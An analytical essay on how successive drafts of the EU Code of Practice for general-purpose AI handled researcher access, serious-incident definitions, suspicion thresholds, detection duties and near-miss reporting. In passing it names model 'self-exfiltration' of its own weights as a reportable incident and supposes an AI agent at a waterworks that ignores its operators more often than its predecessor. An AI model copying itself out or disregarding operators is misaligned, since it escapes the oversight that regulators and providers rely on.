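The European Commission's third draft dropped the phrase "non-restrictive access". Under Measure II.11.2, a provider would run a research programme offering API access, with free credits for legitimate, non-commercial research related to systemic risks. The provider would publish criteria for judging applications, based on applicants' relevant work or academic experience.

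The drafters said they changed the text because stakeholders were concerned about the phrase. The new text clarified that API access was enough and that providers could apply stricter criteria to more sensitive models. The change addressed Microsoft's objection to the wording, though the drafters named no one and others may have objected too. In response to complaints about paperwork, the drafters also let providers report the results of outside assessments in consolidated form.

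The 30-day limit on granting access disappeared along with the other KPIs, and no other deadline replaced it. The third draft had a separate 30-day limit for publication. A provider's disclosure procedure could make researchers wait at most that long between notifying the provider and publishing, unless publishing would significantly increase systemic risks. This was half the notice period in the December KPI.

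The December measure covered only models as released. Providers would now also have to give researchers access to more sensitive versions that lack certain safeguards. These could be, for example, base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. Researchers could use these versions to see what a criminal might obtain if the safeguards failed.

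Providers also could not store and analyse researchers' prompts or the model's answers without the researchers' express permission. Otherwise, a company could watch an investigation as it happened and fix only the examples the researcher had tried.

The safe harbour now had definite terms. A provider would take no "legal or technical retaliation", which would presumably include closing an account, against assessors for their testing or for publishing findings. In return, assessors could not intentionally:

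- disrupt the service without permission;
- access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data without the user's explicit consent.

They also could not use their findings to threaten anyone, and had to follow the provider's disclosure procedure. If they came across user data, they had to report it immediately, keep it confidential and delete it as soon as the law allowed.

The March changes therefore favoured providers on who could get access and how soon, but favoured researchers on what they could study and when they could publish. On researcher access, the third draft was far more demanding than the first, although the Ada Lovelace Institute judged that the Code's safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft".

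Critics on both sides remained dissatisfied. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, that the Code might merely legitimise existing practices, and found the role of external evaluations still unclear. Microsoft argued in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code should make external assessment optional both before and after release. The company sent that paper to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the Lobbyregister.

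Microsoft argued that Recital 114 of the AI Act lets providers choose internal or external testing. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, similarly argued that the Act did not provide for external evaluators before release. Microsoft added that the science of evaluation was immature and qualified assessors were scarce. These practical arguments are stronger for assessment before release, when a shortage of assessors could delay a launch. A research programme for a model already on the market doesn't delay its launch, and the provider loses little if few qualified people apply.

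### Part of monitoring in July

The final text has no separate commitment on external assessors. Samwald and colleagues put researcher access in Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring, where the stated purpose of that access is "to facilitate" the monitoring. They put outside evaluation before release in Appendix 3.5, a separate provision.

The drafters published no reason for the move. They may have been tidying the text, since the monitoring lists in the second and third drafts already included support for independent studies. The move also gave the duty a somewhat firmer legal basis, though it is not known whether the drafters intended this. Recital 114 offers a choice between internal and external testing, but it names post-market monitoring as one way to manage systemic risk, and a provider is unlikely to monitor a model's risks well if it excludes the people most likely to find them.

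Access remained compulsory, despite Microsoft's main request, and became broader in two respects. Researchers can now study the version with "the fewest" safeguards for the risk in question, whereas under the March draft a provider could have chosen one that lacked only some of them. They can also read any chains of thought from that version and from the most capable released version.

Most of the other changes since March favoured providers:

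- A provider need not give access for a particular risk if its model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. The third draft had a comparable exemption only for assessment before release.
- The provider has to admit only an "adequate number" of evaluators, so it can turn away qualified applicants once it has enough.
- Access can be through an API, on the provider's premises, on hardware it supplies or through published parameters. On-site access protects a dangerous version from theft, but makes research slower.
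- The provider may store and analyse researchers' results to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It still needs their permission to train its models on their tests.
- The longest normal delay before publication is now 30 business days, about six weeks, and the provider can extend it where "exceptionally necessary".

Six weeks is still shorter than the 60 days proposed in December. Publishing a model's parameters now counts as a way of giving access even if the model is not fully open source, which helps open-weight providers. But a company that publishes only a version trained to refuse harmful requests may still have to give evaluators one with fewer safeguards.

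Measure 3.5 keeps the promise not to retaliate, though it does not use the term "safe harbour". The drafters added a condition that evaluators must not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public. This is reasonable when the provider gives evaluators models that will not refuse dangerous requests. The drafters also relaxed the condition on user data, so evaluators must comply with EU law but do not always need the user's explicit consent.

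The promise covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the provider has admitted. A researcher who tests the model through an ordinary account, perhaps after the provider has rejected their application, probably cannot rely on it. Such researchers are also the most exposed to the provider's terms of use, because they lack the permission to test that admitted evaluators have. The December KPI was arguably wider, since it covered external assessors who acted in good faith and followed the rules of engagement.

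Researchers' findings are also less certain to reach the AI Office. The December draft would have had providers include in the Model Report any report that an outside assessor sent them. Measure 7.4 of the final text requires this only for available reports by evaluators working under Appendix 3.5. Other researchers' findings may still be included, because Measure 7.3 calls for all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The provider makes the first judgement of relevance, but a researcher who disagrees can publish the findings after the waiting period.

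## Which harms count as a serious incident

When a provider learns that its model has contributed to some harm, it has to decide whether the Code requires a report. The starting point is Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's second draft reproduces in full. Under that article, an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" counts as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

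- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The thresholds are uneven. Harm to health, property or the environment has to be serious. A disruption has to be both serious and irreversible, which is a strict test because most outages are temporary. Any breach of fundamental rights counts. Read literally, this includes unlawfully rejecting a single job applicant. It also includes a single leak of personal data, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. Rights breaches could therefore easily be the largest of the four categories, and the drafters handled them least consistently.

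### A definition written for systems

The definition concerns AI systems, but the reporting duty falls on model providers, so a provider may have to assess an incident in a system that it did not build and cannot inspect.

The word "malfunctioning" also fits models poorly. If a criminal asks a chatbot for malware and gets working code, the chatbot has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. A provider could call this an "incident", but it could also argue that the model did what the user asked and that the criminal caused the harm. Some events involve no AI system, such as thieves copying a model's parameters from its developer's servers.

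The natural way to read Article 55 is to replace "system" with "model" in the definition of a serious incident, since the duty would otherwise have little content. Somebody still has to work out what that substitution means in practice. The Commission has since treated reports about systems and models separately. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites two templates that the Commission published in 2025, one for high-risk systems and one for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

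### An open question, then a partial answer

In November 2024, Measure 18 of the European Commission's first draft committed signatories to reporting serious incidents "as far as they originate from" their models, but did not define "serious incident". Below the measure, the drafters asked readers whether to use the definition in Article 3(49) of the AI Act or whether another would suit these models better. Article 3(49) probably applied in the meantime, because the draft's opening statement gave terms the same meaning as in the Act unless the context or a definition in the Code indicated otherwise.

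The second draft, in December, said that the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act would apply unless the AI Office issued other guidance. But signatories would focus on serious incidents that were "more feasible to identify". The draft's examples, which referred to the Act, covered items (a), (b) and (d) of the definition in full but omitted item (c), on fundamental rights.

Rights breaches remained in the definition. The qualification concerned how providers searched for incidents, and the words "such as" left the list of examples open. A provider that suspected its model was involved in a rights breach would still have had to investigate and, if it confirmed the suspicion, report the breach. But providers would seldom suspect breaches they weren't looking for. The draft also instructed signatories to devote more resources to incidents that were more severe and had stronger evidence of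 the model's involvement. Evidence of discrimination tends to be scattered across many individual decisions, so this instruction would probably have given rights breaches even lower priority.

The drafters said they made the December changes because respondents had asked for clarity about what a serious incident was, how providers would identify one and how they would report it. That explains why they adopted a definition, but not why they singled out three of its four items. The only explanation for that is the phrase "more feasible to identify".

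### Are rights breaches too hard to find?

A reasonable argument for the phrase is that breaches of fundamental rights are harder to identify than deaths or power cuts, which leave visible traces and are usually investigated. A breach is a legal conclusion. To establish that recruitment software had discriminated unlawfully, a model provider would need to know how the employer used the software's scores, how comparable applicants fared and whether the law allowed the difference in treatment. The employer holds most of this information. The rejected applicants may not know that software assessed them, and a court might take years to rule. Because item (c) has no severity threshold, a provider that searched thoroughly could also spend much of its time on minor cases.

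The second draft contained some evidence against this argument. One of its considerations for choosing systemic risks was whether a risk could be "meaningfully assessed at the level of model providers". The drafters put large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, so they evidently thought providers could assess it at least to some extent.

The two positions are compatible up to a point. A provider can test whether its model ranks the same CV differently under a different name, even if it cannot tell which employers have broken the law. But if the tests reveal such a bias, the provider knows where to look for incidents and could ask the companies that use the model for recruitment what they have seen. The difficulty is therefore smaller than the December wording implied, at least for providers that run the tests.

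It is also odd to look less for a harm because it is hard to detect. The AI Office would hear about a major power cut from the news, even if it did not learn that a model was involved. It would be far less likely to hear about thousands of applicants who never found out why they were rejected, so it would learn more from a provider's report in that case.

### Rights breaches return in March

The drafters dropped the qualification in the European Commission's third draft. They wrote that some stakeholders had raised concerns about the instruction to focus on incidents that were "more easily identifiable", and that others wanted to know how much evidence would trigger a report. They responded with reporting rules for models adapted from Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems.

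Measure II.12.3 of the third draft, which sets different deadlines for different harms, explicitly includes breaches of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, in the same group as serious harm to health, property or the environment. Measure 9.3 of the final text keeps them there. The omission therefore lasted for a single draft, from December to March. Restoring these breaches is one of the few changes to the incident commitment for which the drafters gave a specific reason, though they did not say which stakeholders had complained.

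Neither the third draft nor the final text has its own definition of a serious incident. Their glossaries omit the term but state that the definitions in Article 3 of the Act apply and override any competing interpretation. In practice, a provider has to read Article 3(49) together with the list of harms in the measure on deadlines.

In that list, the drafters adapted the definition to models in two steps. In March, the trigger became an "incident or malfunction" of the model. This replaced the word "system" but still left a problem when a model caused harm while working as its user intended. In July, the trigger became the model's direct or indirect "involvement". This wording covers a criminal's use of a chatbot, because the provider can no longer object that its model functioned correctly.

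The description of harm to people also changed. The March draft did not mention death, and listed "grave harm to a person's physical integrity" separately from serious harm to health. The final text returns to the Act's word, "death". The Act neither mentions nor excludes mental health, and a provider might have read the March wording as referring mainly to bodily injury. The final text specifies that harm to health can be mental, physical or both, so a severe psychological crisis that a chatbot helped to bring on may count.

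### Cybersecurity breaches and stolen weights

The March draft also introduced a kind of incident with no counterpart in Article 3(49): a serious cybersecurity incident involving the model, or the "(self-)exfiltration" of its weights (its parameters).

The first two drafts instead listed theft as a source of risk, meaning something that could lead to harm later, and left it out of the incident commitment. In December the drafters allowed providers to send the AI Office reports they had already made under another framework, giving the example of NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. So they expected some serious incidents to be cybersecurity incidents too, but a breach counted only if it led to one of the four harms.

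The third draft's definition of exfiltration covers access to the weights and their transfer out of secure storage, whether by an outsider or by the model itself ("self-exfiltration"). It also covers associated assets, such as training code and unpublished insights about algorithms. The final text keeps nearly the same definition, but changes "incident" to "breach" and specifically mentions cyberattacks. An attack therefore counts whether it targets the provider or criminals use the model to help them attack another organisation.

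The drafters did not explain this addition. Their note says that they adapted the rules for high-risk systems, but those rules depend on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention cybersecurity. Their reasons can only be inferred. One may be that Article 55(1)(d) separately requires providers to protect their models and physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Another may be that theft cannot be undone. Thieves can remove a stolen model's safeguards and use the model where the provider cannot see it, so a provider that waited for visible harm might never have anything to report.

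The addition is the clearest example of the Code's list of harms going further than the Act's. If the Act's definition overrides the Code's, a provider could argue that a theft that has not yet harmed anyone is not a serious incident, so the commitment to report it does not apply. This argument is weak for a signatory, because it would make the reference to exfiltration almost pointless. A regulator could also say that theft is serious harm to property, although the owner still has its own copy. But a provider that has not signed the Code, and is bound only by Article 55, would have a much better case for not reporting a theft.

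### Discrimination leaves the list of systemic risks

When the drafters restored rights breaches to the incident commitment, they also removed discrimination from the compulsory list of systemic risks. That list determines what a provider must assess in advance and monitor after release, while the incident commitment covers what it must report after the event.

| Text | Treatment of discrimination in the risk list |
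|---|---|
| First draft | Compulsory: large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies |
| Second draft | Compulsory, but limited to discrimination caused by the model's own tendencies, excluding intentional misuse |
| Third draft | An example in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration" |
| Final text | An example that providers must draw on when compiling their own list of possible risks |

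The March appendix also included privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The drafters said they had focused the compulsory list on risks specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". They stressed that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but thought the Act's rules on AI systems or other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, would address them better.

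They had a basis for this in the text of the AI Act. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and Article 3(64) defines those as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants, so discrimination in general is hard to describe as a risk specific to the most advanced models.

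Rights organisations protested within days. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the drafters had excluded risks that the Act had already identified. Recital 110 refers to international approaches that count harmful bias, discrimination and harms to privacy among the risks of these models. CDT added that the draft made privacy risks optional and omitted environmental risks. The second claim was mistaken, because the appendix of other risks includes the environment. CDT's Laura Lazaro Cabrera told Euronews (2025) that the draft had confirmed a widespread fear that dealing with the most serious rights risks "would remain optional".

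Two letters to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, made similar points. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations objected to the "downgrading" of fundamental rights and risks from abusive images to voluntary measures in an appendix. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), from people who had negotiated the AI Act, made a more detailed legal argument. They compared the Act with the Digital Services Act and argued that once a model is classed as having systemic risk, its provider must deal with any systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights. In their view, these risks "do not need further narrowing on severity or significance".

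The disagreement is about Article 3(65), which sets two conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on things such as health, safety and fundamental rights. The negotiators were right that the second condition includes fundamental rights, so the Code could not have excluded them as a category. But a risk to fundamental rights must still meet the first condition. CDT's appeal to Recital 110 is the stronger argument because it shows that the legislators had discrimination in mind when they wrote about these models, although a recital cannot override an article.

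CAIDP, a research centre on AI policy, called the change "UNACCEPTABLE" and argued that it contradicted Article 56(4) of the Act. That argument seems weaker, because the article's rule about considering everyone's interests does not determine which risks a code must make compulsory.

The drafters' claim that other laws deal with discrimination better is only partly convincing. A provider of recruitment software has its own duties under the Act, including incident reporting. But if hundreds of companies build products on one biased model, each sees only its own customers' complaints. The model provider is better placed than any of them to notice that the complaints have a common cause.

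The March draft was inconsistent about whether the rights risks had become "optional". Under Measure II.3.1, signatories "shall" select other systemic risks that they can reasonably foresee and that are specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. This is a duty, though the provider judges which risks meet those conditions. In a note on the appendix, however, the drafters described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate". The critics' reading was therefore fair, and the drafters had encouraged it. The drafters had also made risk tiers compulsory only for the four risks on the main list, so even a provider that selected discrimination as a risk could have assessed it less formally.

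*Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, suggested a political motive. It reported that a participant at a workshop for civil society described a need to reduce the requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids naming speakers. An anonymous remark by one participant is poor evidence of why the drafters acted, and they published a legal reason for the change. Still, the change suited several companies. Providers had asked for it before the third draft, and in April Microsoft asked the drafters to restrict the list further, to risks that a provider can assess at the model level.

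The Ada Lovelace Institute also noted that the third draft had narrowed the range of risks, although it considered the draft significant progress overall.

### What changed in July

The final text gave fundamental rights a firmer place than the March draft had, though it did not put discrimination back on the compulsory list. Risks to fundamental rights are now one of five types of risk that every signatory must consider through a structured process. The appendix on risks, which vice-chair Alexander Zacherl reproduces on the unofficial *Code of Practice* (2025) website, gives non-discrimination and privacy as examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they list possible risks. The drafters also expanded the possible sources of systemic risk to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". A provider must consider discrimination, but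 it can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. It says the list of four compulsory risks hardly mentions fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation. This is true of the list, but less so of the appendix as a whole. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS complained that the private sector's interests had taken priority over civil society's requests for stronger protection of rights. In March, WITNESS had asked the Commission to address the definition of systemic risk, which it considered too narrow.

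The risk list affects incident reporting indirectly, through the monitoring duty. A provider that decides discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model must still report any rights breach it knows the model was involved in, but it does not have to monitor for such breaches. It would mostly learn of them from the press and from complaints by users or other companies. Its position would be fairly close to that under the December draft, which counted rights breaches as incidents but let providers concentrate on looking for other things.

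### Three cases under the four texts

Three hypothetical cases show how much the wording matters. In the first, criminals use a model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's patient records for a week, without seriously harming any patient. In the second, recruitment software built on a model systematically marks down older applicants, in breach of EU equality law. In the third, intruders copy the weights of a closed model, but nobody has yet used the copy. The table is based on the assumptions that the model's involvement is clear and that, for the first draft, Article 3(49) is the fallback.

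| Case | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records shut down for a week | Doubtful, because the disruption is reversible | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity incident | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Discrimination in job screening | Yes | Yes, but outside the suggested focus | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen weights, no harm yet | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

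The hospital case is doubtful under both early drafts, although it looks like the most obvious serious incident of the three. Even if the hospital qualifies as critical infrastructure, its records come back after a week, so the disruption is not permanent. The answer would change if the attackers had destroyed the records permanently, or if a patient had died because doctors could not see them. From March onwards, a serious cyberattack counts in its own right, so these questions no longer matter. The July wording is the safest basis for a report, because under the March draft a provider could have argued that its model writing the malware was not an "incident or malfunction".

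The definition applies to the discrimination case in the same way throughout, but the provider's chance of finding out about the harm changes. The second draft's description of the discrimination risk mentioned almost exactly this situation, the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions. A provider that placed the risk in its highest tier would have had to monitor for it, even though the incident commitment focused elsewhere. The final text may not require that monitoring.

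The definition changed most in its treatment of the theft. Under the first draft, the AI Office might have heard about the theft anyway through a different provision, Sub-Measure 20.4, which required signatories to notify the Office if they had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise". The theft of a dangerous model could well have met that test. The second draft kept only a general reference to notifying the Office of substantial systemic risks "where appropriate", and the third draft dropped it from the commitment on notifications. The March rule on exfiltration is narrower than the dropped provision, but a provider can't avoid it by deciding that the stolen model is not dangerous enough.

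## Finding incidents and tying them to a model

A provider can report a harm only if it learns of the harm and connects it to its model. The drafters therefore had to decide how hard providers should look and how sure they should be before reporting. The two decisions are linked because a provider that gathers little information will rarely have grounds to suspect anything, even if the threshold for reporting is low.

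### How indirect can a cause be?

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms. A model that ran a power station's controls and wrongly shut the station down would cause harm directly. More often, a person or product comes between the model and the harm, such as another company's product, a criminal who uses the model's code or a doctor who trusts its answer. Most reportable incidents will probably be indirect, so the scope of the reporting duty depends heavily on how broadly "indirectly" is interpreted.

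Incident reporting needs a limit on how remote a model's role in a harm can be. If an arsonist asks a chatbot for a bus timetable and then for help disabling a building's fire alarm, both answers are part of the chain of events, but only the second seems worth reporting. One test could be whether the harm would have happened without the model. Another could be whether the model made the harm substantially more likely, which is easier to apply when nobody can know what would otherwise have happened.

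The phrase "as far as they originate from" in the European Commission's first draft sounds narrower than Article 3(49), since a crime arguably originates from the criminal even if a model helped. The drafters had evidently not settled the point, because they also asked readers when a model should count as having "indirectly led" to an incident.

The drafters dropped "originate" in December 2024, and from then on they covered indirect involvement without defining it. The closest they came to setting a limit was requiring a provider's incident report to describe the model outputs that led to the harm. This suggests that an output must have contributed to the harm, and that it isn't enough for someone involved to have used the model.

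### From confirmation to reasonable suspicion

The European Commission's second draft would have committed signatories to set aside enough resources to investigate "any suspicion" that their model was directly or indirectly involved in a serious incident. They would have had to report the incident only if they confirmed the suspicion.

The draft did not make clear what providers had to confirm. A provider with good records can often establish that someone used its model, but it is much harder, and sometimes impossible, to establish whether the model's answers led to the harm. The draft's list of report contents suggested the easier test, because it included the model "potentially involved". A cautious company could still have applied the harder test, and it had no deadline for finishing its investigation.

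After respondents asked for clarity on this point, the drafters set different thresholds for different harms in the European Commission's third draft, then made them more uniform in the final text.

| Harm | Suspicion needed in the third draft | Suspicion needed in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No provision for suspected cases | Reasonable suspicion |
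| Serious cybersecurity incident or breach | No provision for suspected cases | Reasonable suspicion |
| Death (in the third draft, grave physical harm) | Any suspicion | Reasonable suspicion |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights | A reasonable likelihood, which the provider has established | Reasonable suspicion |

The March thresholds largely reproduced those in Article 73. Under that article, the provider of a high-risk system has to report a death as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and most other incidents once it has established that one is reasonably likely. The adapted version oddly gave infrastructure incidents the shortest deadline but made no provision for suspected cases. Read literally, the draft allowed a provider to hold off reporting a blackout until it knew that its model had led to the blackout.

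Reasonable suspicion is now enough to require a report for all four groups of harm. Under Measure 9.3 of the final text by Samwald and colleagues, a provider must report if its model's involvement led to the harm, or if the provider "establish[es] or suspect[s] with reasonable likelihood" a causal relationship. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, also reads the infrastructure rule as covering a model "reasonably suspected" of causing a disruption.

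The change made reports of infrastructure and cybersecurity incidents more likely, but it raised the threshold for reporting deaths, for which any suspicion had been enough in March. Samwald and colleagues did not explain the change or define "reasonable likelihood", which requires less than proof but could mean anything from a realistic possibility to better than even odds.

Microsoft had wanted a stricter threshold, proposing in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that any reporting beyond "confirmed serious incidents" should be voluntary. It mainly objected to reporting near misses, but its wording would also have made reporting suspected incidents voluntary. It argued that the Act covers only confirmed incidents, and that focusing on these would give providers legal clarity and free more staff to respond to incidents.

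The legal argument is doubtful, because Article 55 refers to "relevant information about serious incidents" without specifying how certain a provider must be, and Article 73 expressly covers suspected links for high-risk systems. The argument about staff is better, because writing up weak suspicions takes time from people who could be dealing with a real emergency. But a company that waits for confirmation may leave the AI Office unaware of a danger while there is still time to limit it.

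Since December, the drafters have also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a link that it disputes. Under a recital in the final text, the AI Office will treat the information as confidential in accordance with Article 78 of the Act. A company might still worry that someone suing it could obtain the report and use it.

The drafters weakened the duty to investigate as they lowered the reporting threshold. From March, signatories committed to investigating the causes and effects of serious incidents, but no longer expressly promised to investigate any suspicion that a model was involved. They therefore have no duty to report a suspicion that falls short of a reasonable likelihood, and no clear duty to investigate it.

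The final text is also ambiguous about when the reporting period starts. It runs from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's "involvement" in the incident. A company may know immediately that a victim had used its chatbot, but begin to suspect that the conversations contributed to the harm only when it reads them weeks later. If the period starts on the first date, the deadline could pass before the company has any reason to report.

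### Where providers must look

The first draft did not list methods for finding incidents. Signatories would set up processes and designate staff. The drafters asked whether any technical standards could help automate or streamline reports to the AI Office.

In December, the drafters listed methods that providers "may for example" use:

- making it easier for customers, users and other third parties to report incidents, either to the provider or directly to the authorities;
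- checking user logs for worrying requests and answers;
- using watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model's output, or other ways of tracing content back to the model;
- reviewing police and media reports, social media, dark web forums and outside research.

The only firm commitment was to use "appropriate methods" that suited the provider's business model and how it deployed its models. The instruction to put more resources into incidents with stronger evidence was partly circular, since evidence is often weak because nobody has looked for it. Commitment II.12 of the European Commission's third draft replaced the strength of the evidence with the model's "degree of involvement". That is a better measure of what matters, but a provider may not know how involved its model was until it has investigated.

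All the methods remained optional in March. The drafters added incident databases to the sources a provider might review, and made logging subject to the same feasibility condition as in the monitoring measure. They joined the methods with "or", so a provider could have argued that one was enough.

In July, Samwald and colleagues made two of them firm. Under Measure 9.1, a provider "will" review other sources of information, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The examples no longer include dark web forums. The provider will also help users, other companies and third parties report incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels. Logging and watermarks are still optional, because a provider only has to consider the example methods in the measure on post-market monitoring.

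The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, describes both firm duties as requirements and says that providers must enable reports "through clear channels". The latter claim goes slightly further than the Code, which requires providers to inform people of reporting channels "if available" and lists setting one up among the optional monitoring methods. A company without its own channel might argue that it only has to direct people to the AI Office's, if the Office has one.

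### What a provider can see

Neither firm duty requires access to anyone's conversations, so providers of open-weight models and companies whose customers refuse to share data can carry out both. But providers using these methods mostly find harms that someone else has already noticed and linked to AI. If a newspaper reports a fraud without mentioning that the criminals used a model, the provider has little reason to connect the fraud to its product.

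Many providers could learn much more from their own systems. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, AI providers monitor their systems in several stages. Fast automated filters check requests and answers, and slower, more thorough ones examine whatever the first stage flags. The providers also periodically review logs for problems that the earlier checks missed. A company that already does this for its own chatbot would not need a new system to look for incidents, but it would still need people to check the alerts, and their workload grows with the number of users.

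Automated checks also miss many incidents. The same paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those were faults in running services, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a provider would miss harm to the public. Offline harm is probably harder to detect. No company can see every sign of an incident, and when the effects are spread across many people, detection may depend entirely on reports from those affected.

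Privacy is the main argument against making providers keep more of users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their crimes, and a company that stores these conversations can misuse them or have them stolen. Even with names removed, other details may still identify the person. Microsoft proposed in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that providers should only have to act on other companies' reports. The final text goes further by requiring providers to look at outside sources too, but it comes fairly close to Microsoft's position on customers' data.

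The final text's recital on serious incidents supports collecting information before anything has gone wrong, but providers can decide not to keep logs, which are often the best record of a model's output. A provider without logs that learns of a death from the news may be unable to check what its model wrote. Keeping ordinary conversations for a short period and those flagged by automated checks for longer would reduce the risk to privacy, but the drafters left that choice to providers.

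### A disputed suicide under the four texts

These uncertainties matter most when a model is one of several possible causes. In a hypothetical case, a man with a history of depression talks to a chatbot almost every night for four months and then takes his own life. His family finds the conversations and gives them to a newspaper. The chatbot urges him to contact a crisis line in some of them but agrees with him in others that nobody can help. The company that provides both the chatbot and its model says his illness caused his death.

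Under the first draft, the company could argue that the death did not "originate" from its model. His family could answer that Article 3(49) includes indirect causes. The drafters had asked for advice on this kind of question. Until they answered it, the company would have made the first judgement.

Under the second draft, the newspaper article would give the company grounds for suspicion, so it would have to investigate. The company could soon confirm that the conversations took place. If that was enough to confirm the model's involvement, it would have to report the death without undue delay, but it might never report if it had to confirm that the conversations led to his death.

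The third draft was the most demanding in this case. Suicide would presumably count as grave harm to a person's physical integrity, so the company would have to report as soon as it suspected a causal relationship. It would still have to report if it disputed the family's account but thought the family might be right.

Under the final text, the company has to report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model contributed to the man's death, even indirectly. The conversations in which the chatbot reinforced his hopelessness probably meet this test. His illness does not rule out a contribution from the model, because a death can have more than one cause. If the chatbot had directed him towards help in every conversation, the company could reasonably have decided not to report. His family could still contact the AI Office, which might then ask the company why it had not reported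 the death.

The answer is less certain if another company runs the chatbot using the provider's model. The provider may have no record of the conversations, and the newspaper may not mention which model the chatbot used. Unless the chatbot counts as a high-risk system, Article 73 does not require the company that runs it to report the death. The provider would then depend on that company, or on the family, to tell it what happened.

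A rule that made every user's suicide reportable would not solve the problem. Suppose 50 million people use the chatbot, and one in 10,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. That is 5,000 deaths a year, and the AI Office would learn very little from reports on all of them. Now suppose the chatbot raises the risk by a tenth, which adds 500 deaths a year. If the company knows only that a person used the chatbot and died by suicide, the chance that the death would not have happened without it is 500 in 5,500, or about 9%.

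A company could plausibly say that 9% is not a "reasonable likelihood" and report none of these deaths, although its model would cause hundreds of them a year. To discover the effect, it would have to examine the conversations or compare users' death rate with that of similar non-users, and the final text does not specifically require either.

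## Near misses and early warnings

A near miss is an event that almost became a serious incident. Suppose an AI agent at a waterworks tries to open the wrong valve. If contaminated water reaches homes and makes people seriously ill, that is a serious incident. If an operator stops the agent in time, it is a near miss. If nothing has gone wrong at the waterworks, but the provider's tests show that its new model ignores operators more often than the old one did, that is only a sign that the risk is rising.

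The first draft would have required providers to tell the AI Office about near misses and some signs of rising risk. The final Code includes neither duty in that form, but providers must still use near misses in their own risk assessments.

| Text | Near miss with no serious incident afterwards | Near misses before a similar serious incident | Sign that a substantial systemic risk might materialise |
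|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Report | Report | Notice to the AI Office, given strong reason |
| Second draft | Report encouraged | Report encouraged | Notice "where appropriate", with no measure behind it |
| Third draft | No report | Part of a later report on the incident | No separate notice |
| Final text | No report, but possibly an updated Model Report | Part of a later report on the incident, if monitoring detected a pattern | No separate notice |

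### A discrepancy in the first draft

Measure 18 of the European Commission's first draft made a general commitment that covered only serious incidents. Sub-Measure 18.1, which was meant to carry out that commitment, went further by having signatories set up processes to identify, document and report "serious incidents and near-misses" to the AI Office. The drafters did not define a near miss, and none of their questions to readers about incidents mentioned near misses. They may have extended the duty on purpose, or they may have added the words without much thought.

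The European Commission's second draft called the mismatch a "discrepancy". (Its note refers to Commitment 17 and Measure 17.1 of the first draft, but uses the new numbering. Measure 17 of the first draft was about independent experts.) The second draft "encouraged" signatories to report near misses, in line with any guidance from the AI Office, rather than adding near misses to the general promise or deleting them from the sub-measure.

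According to the note, the drafters had "added" near-miss reporting as an encouraged action, which is an odd way to describe making a compulsory report voluntary. The note explains why they had to change something, but not why they chose the weaker option.

Voluntary reporting had a precedent in EU law. The cybersecurity directive NIS2 requires organisations to report significant incidents but lets them choose whether to report near misses. The drafters did not cite it as a model for this change.

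### From incident reports to risk assessment

The European Commission's third draft, in March, dropped the encouragement. Under Measure II.12.2, a provider reporting a serious incident would include "any known near-misses" in which something similar had almost happened before. The AI Office would therefore not learn that the waterworks agent had nearly opened the wrong valve three times until a fourth attempt had made people ill. Even then, it would have to wait for a later report, because the initial report covered only the first seven items on the list of contents and near misses were ninth.

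Near misses also appeared in the measure on updating Model Reports. A provider already updating its report had to take them into account, but the examples of reasons to start an update included serious incidents and not near misses. The drafters did not explain any of this in their notes on the two commitments.

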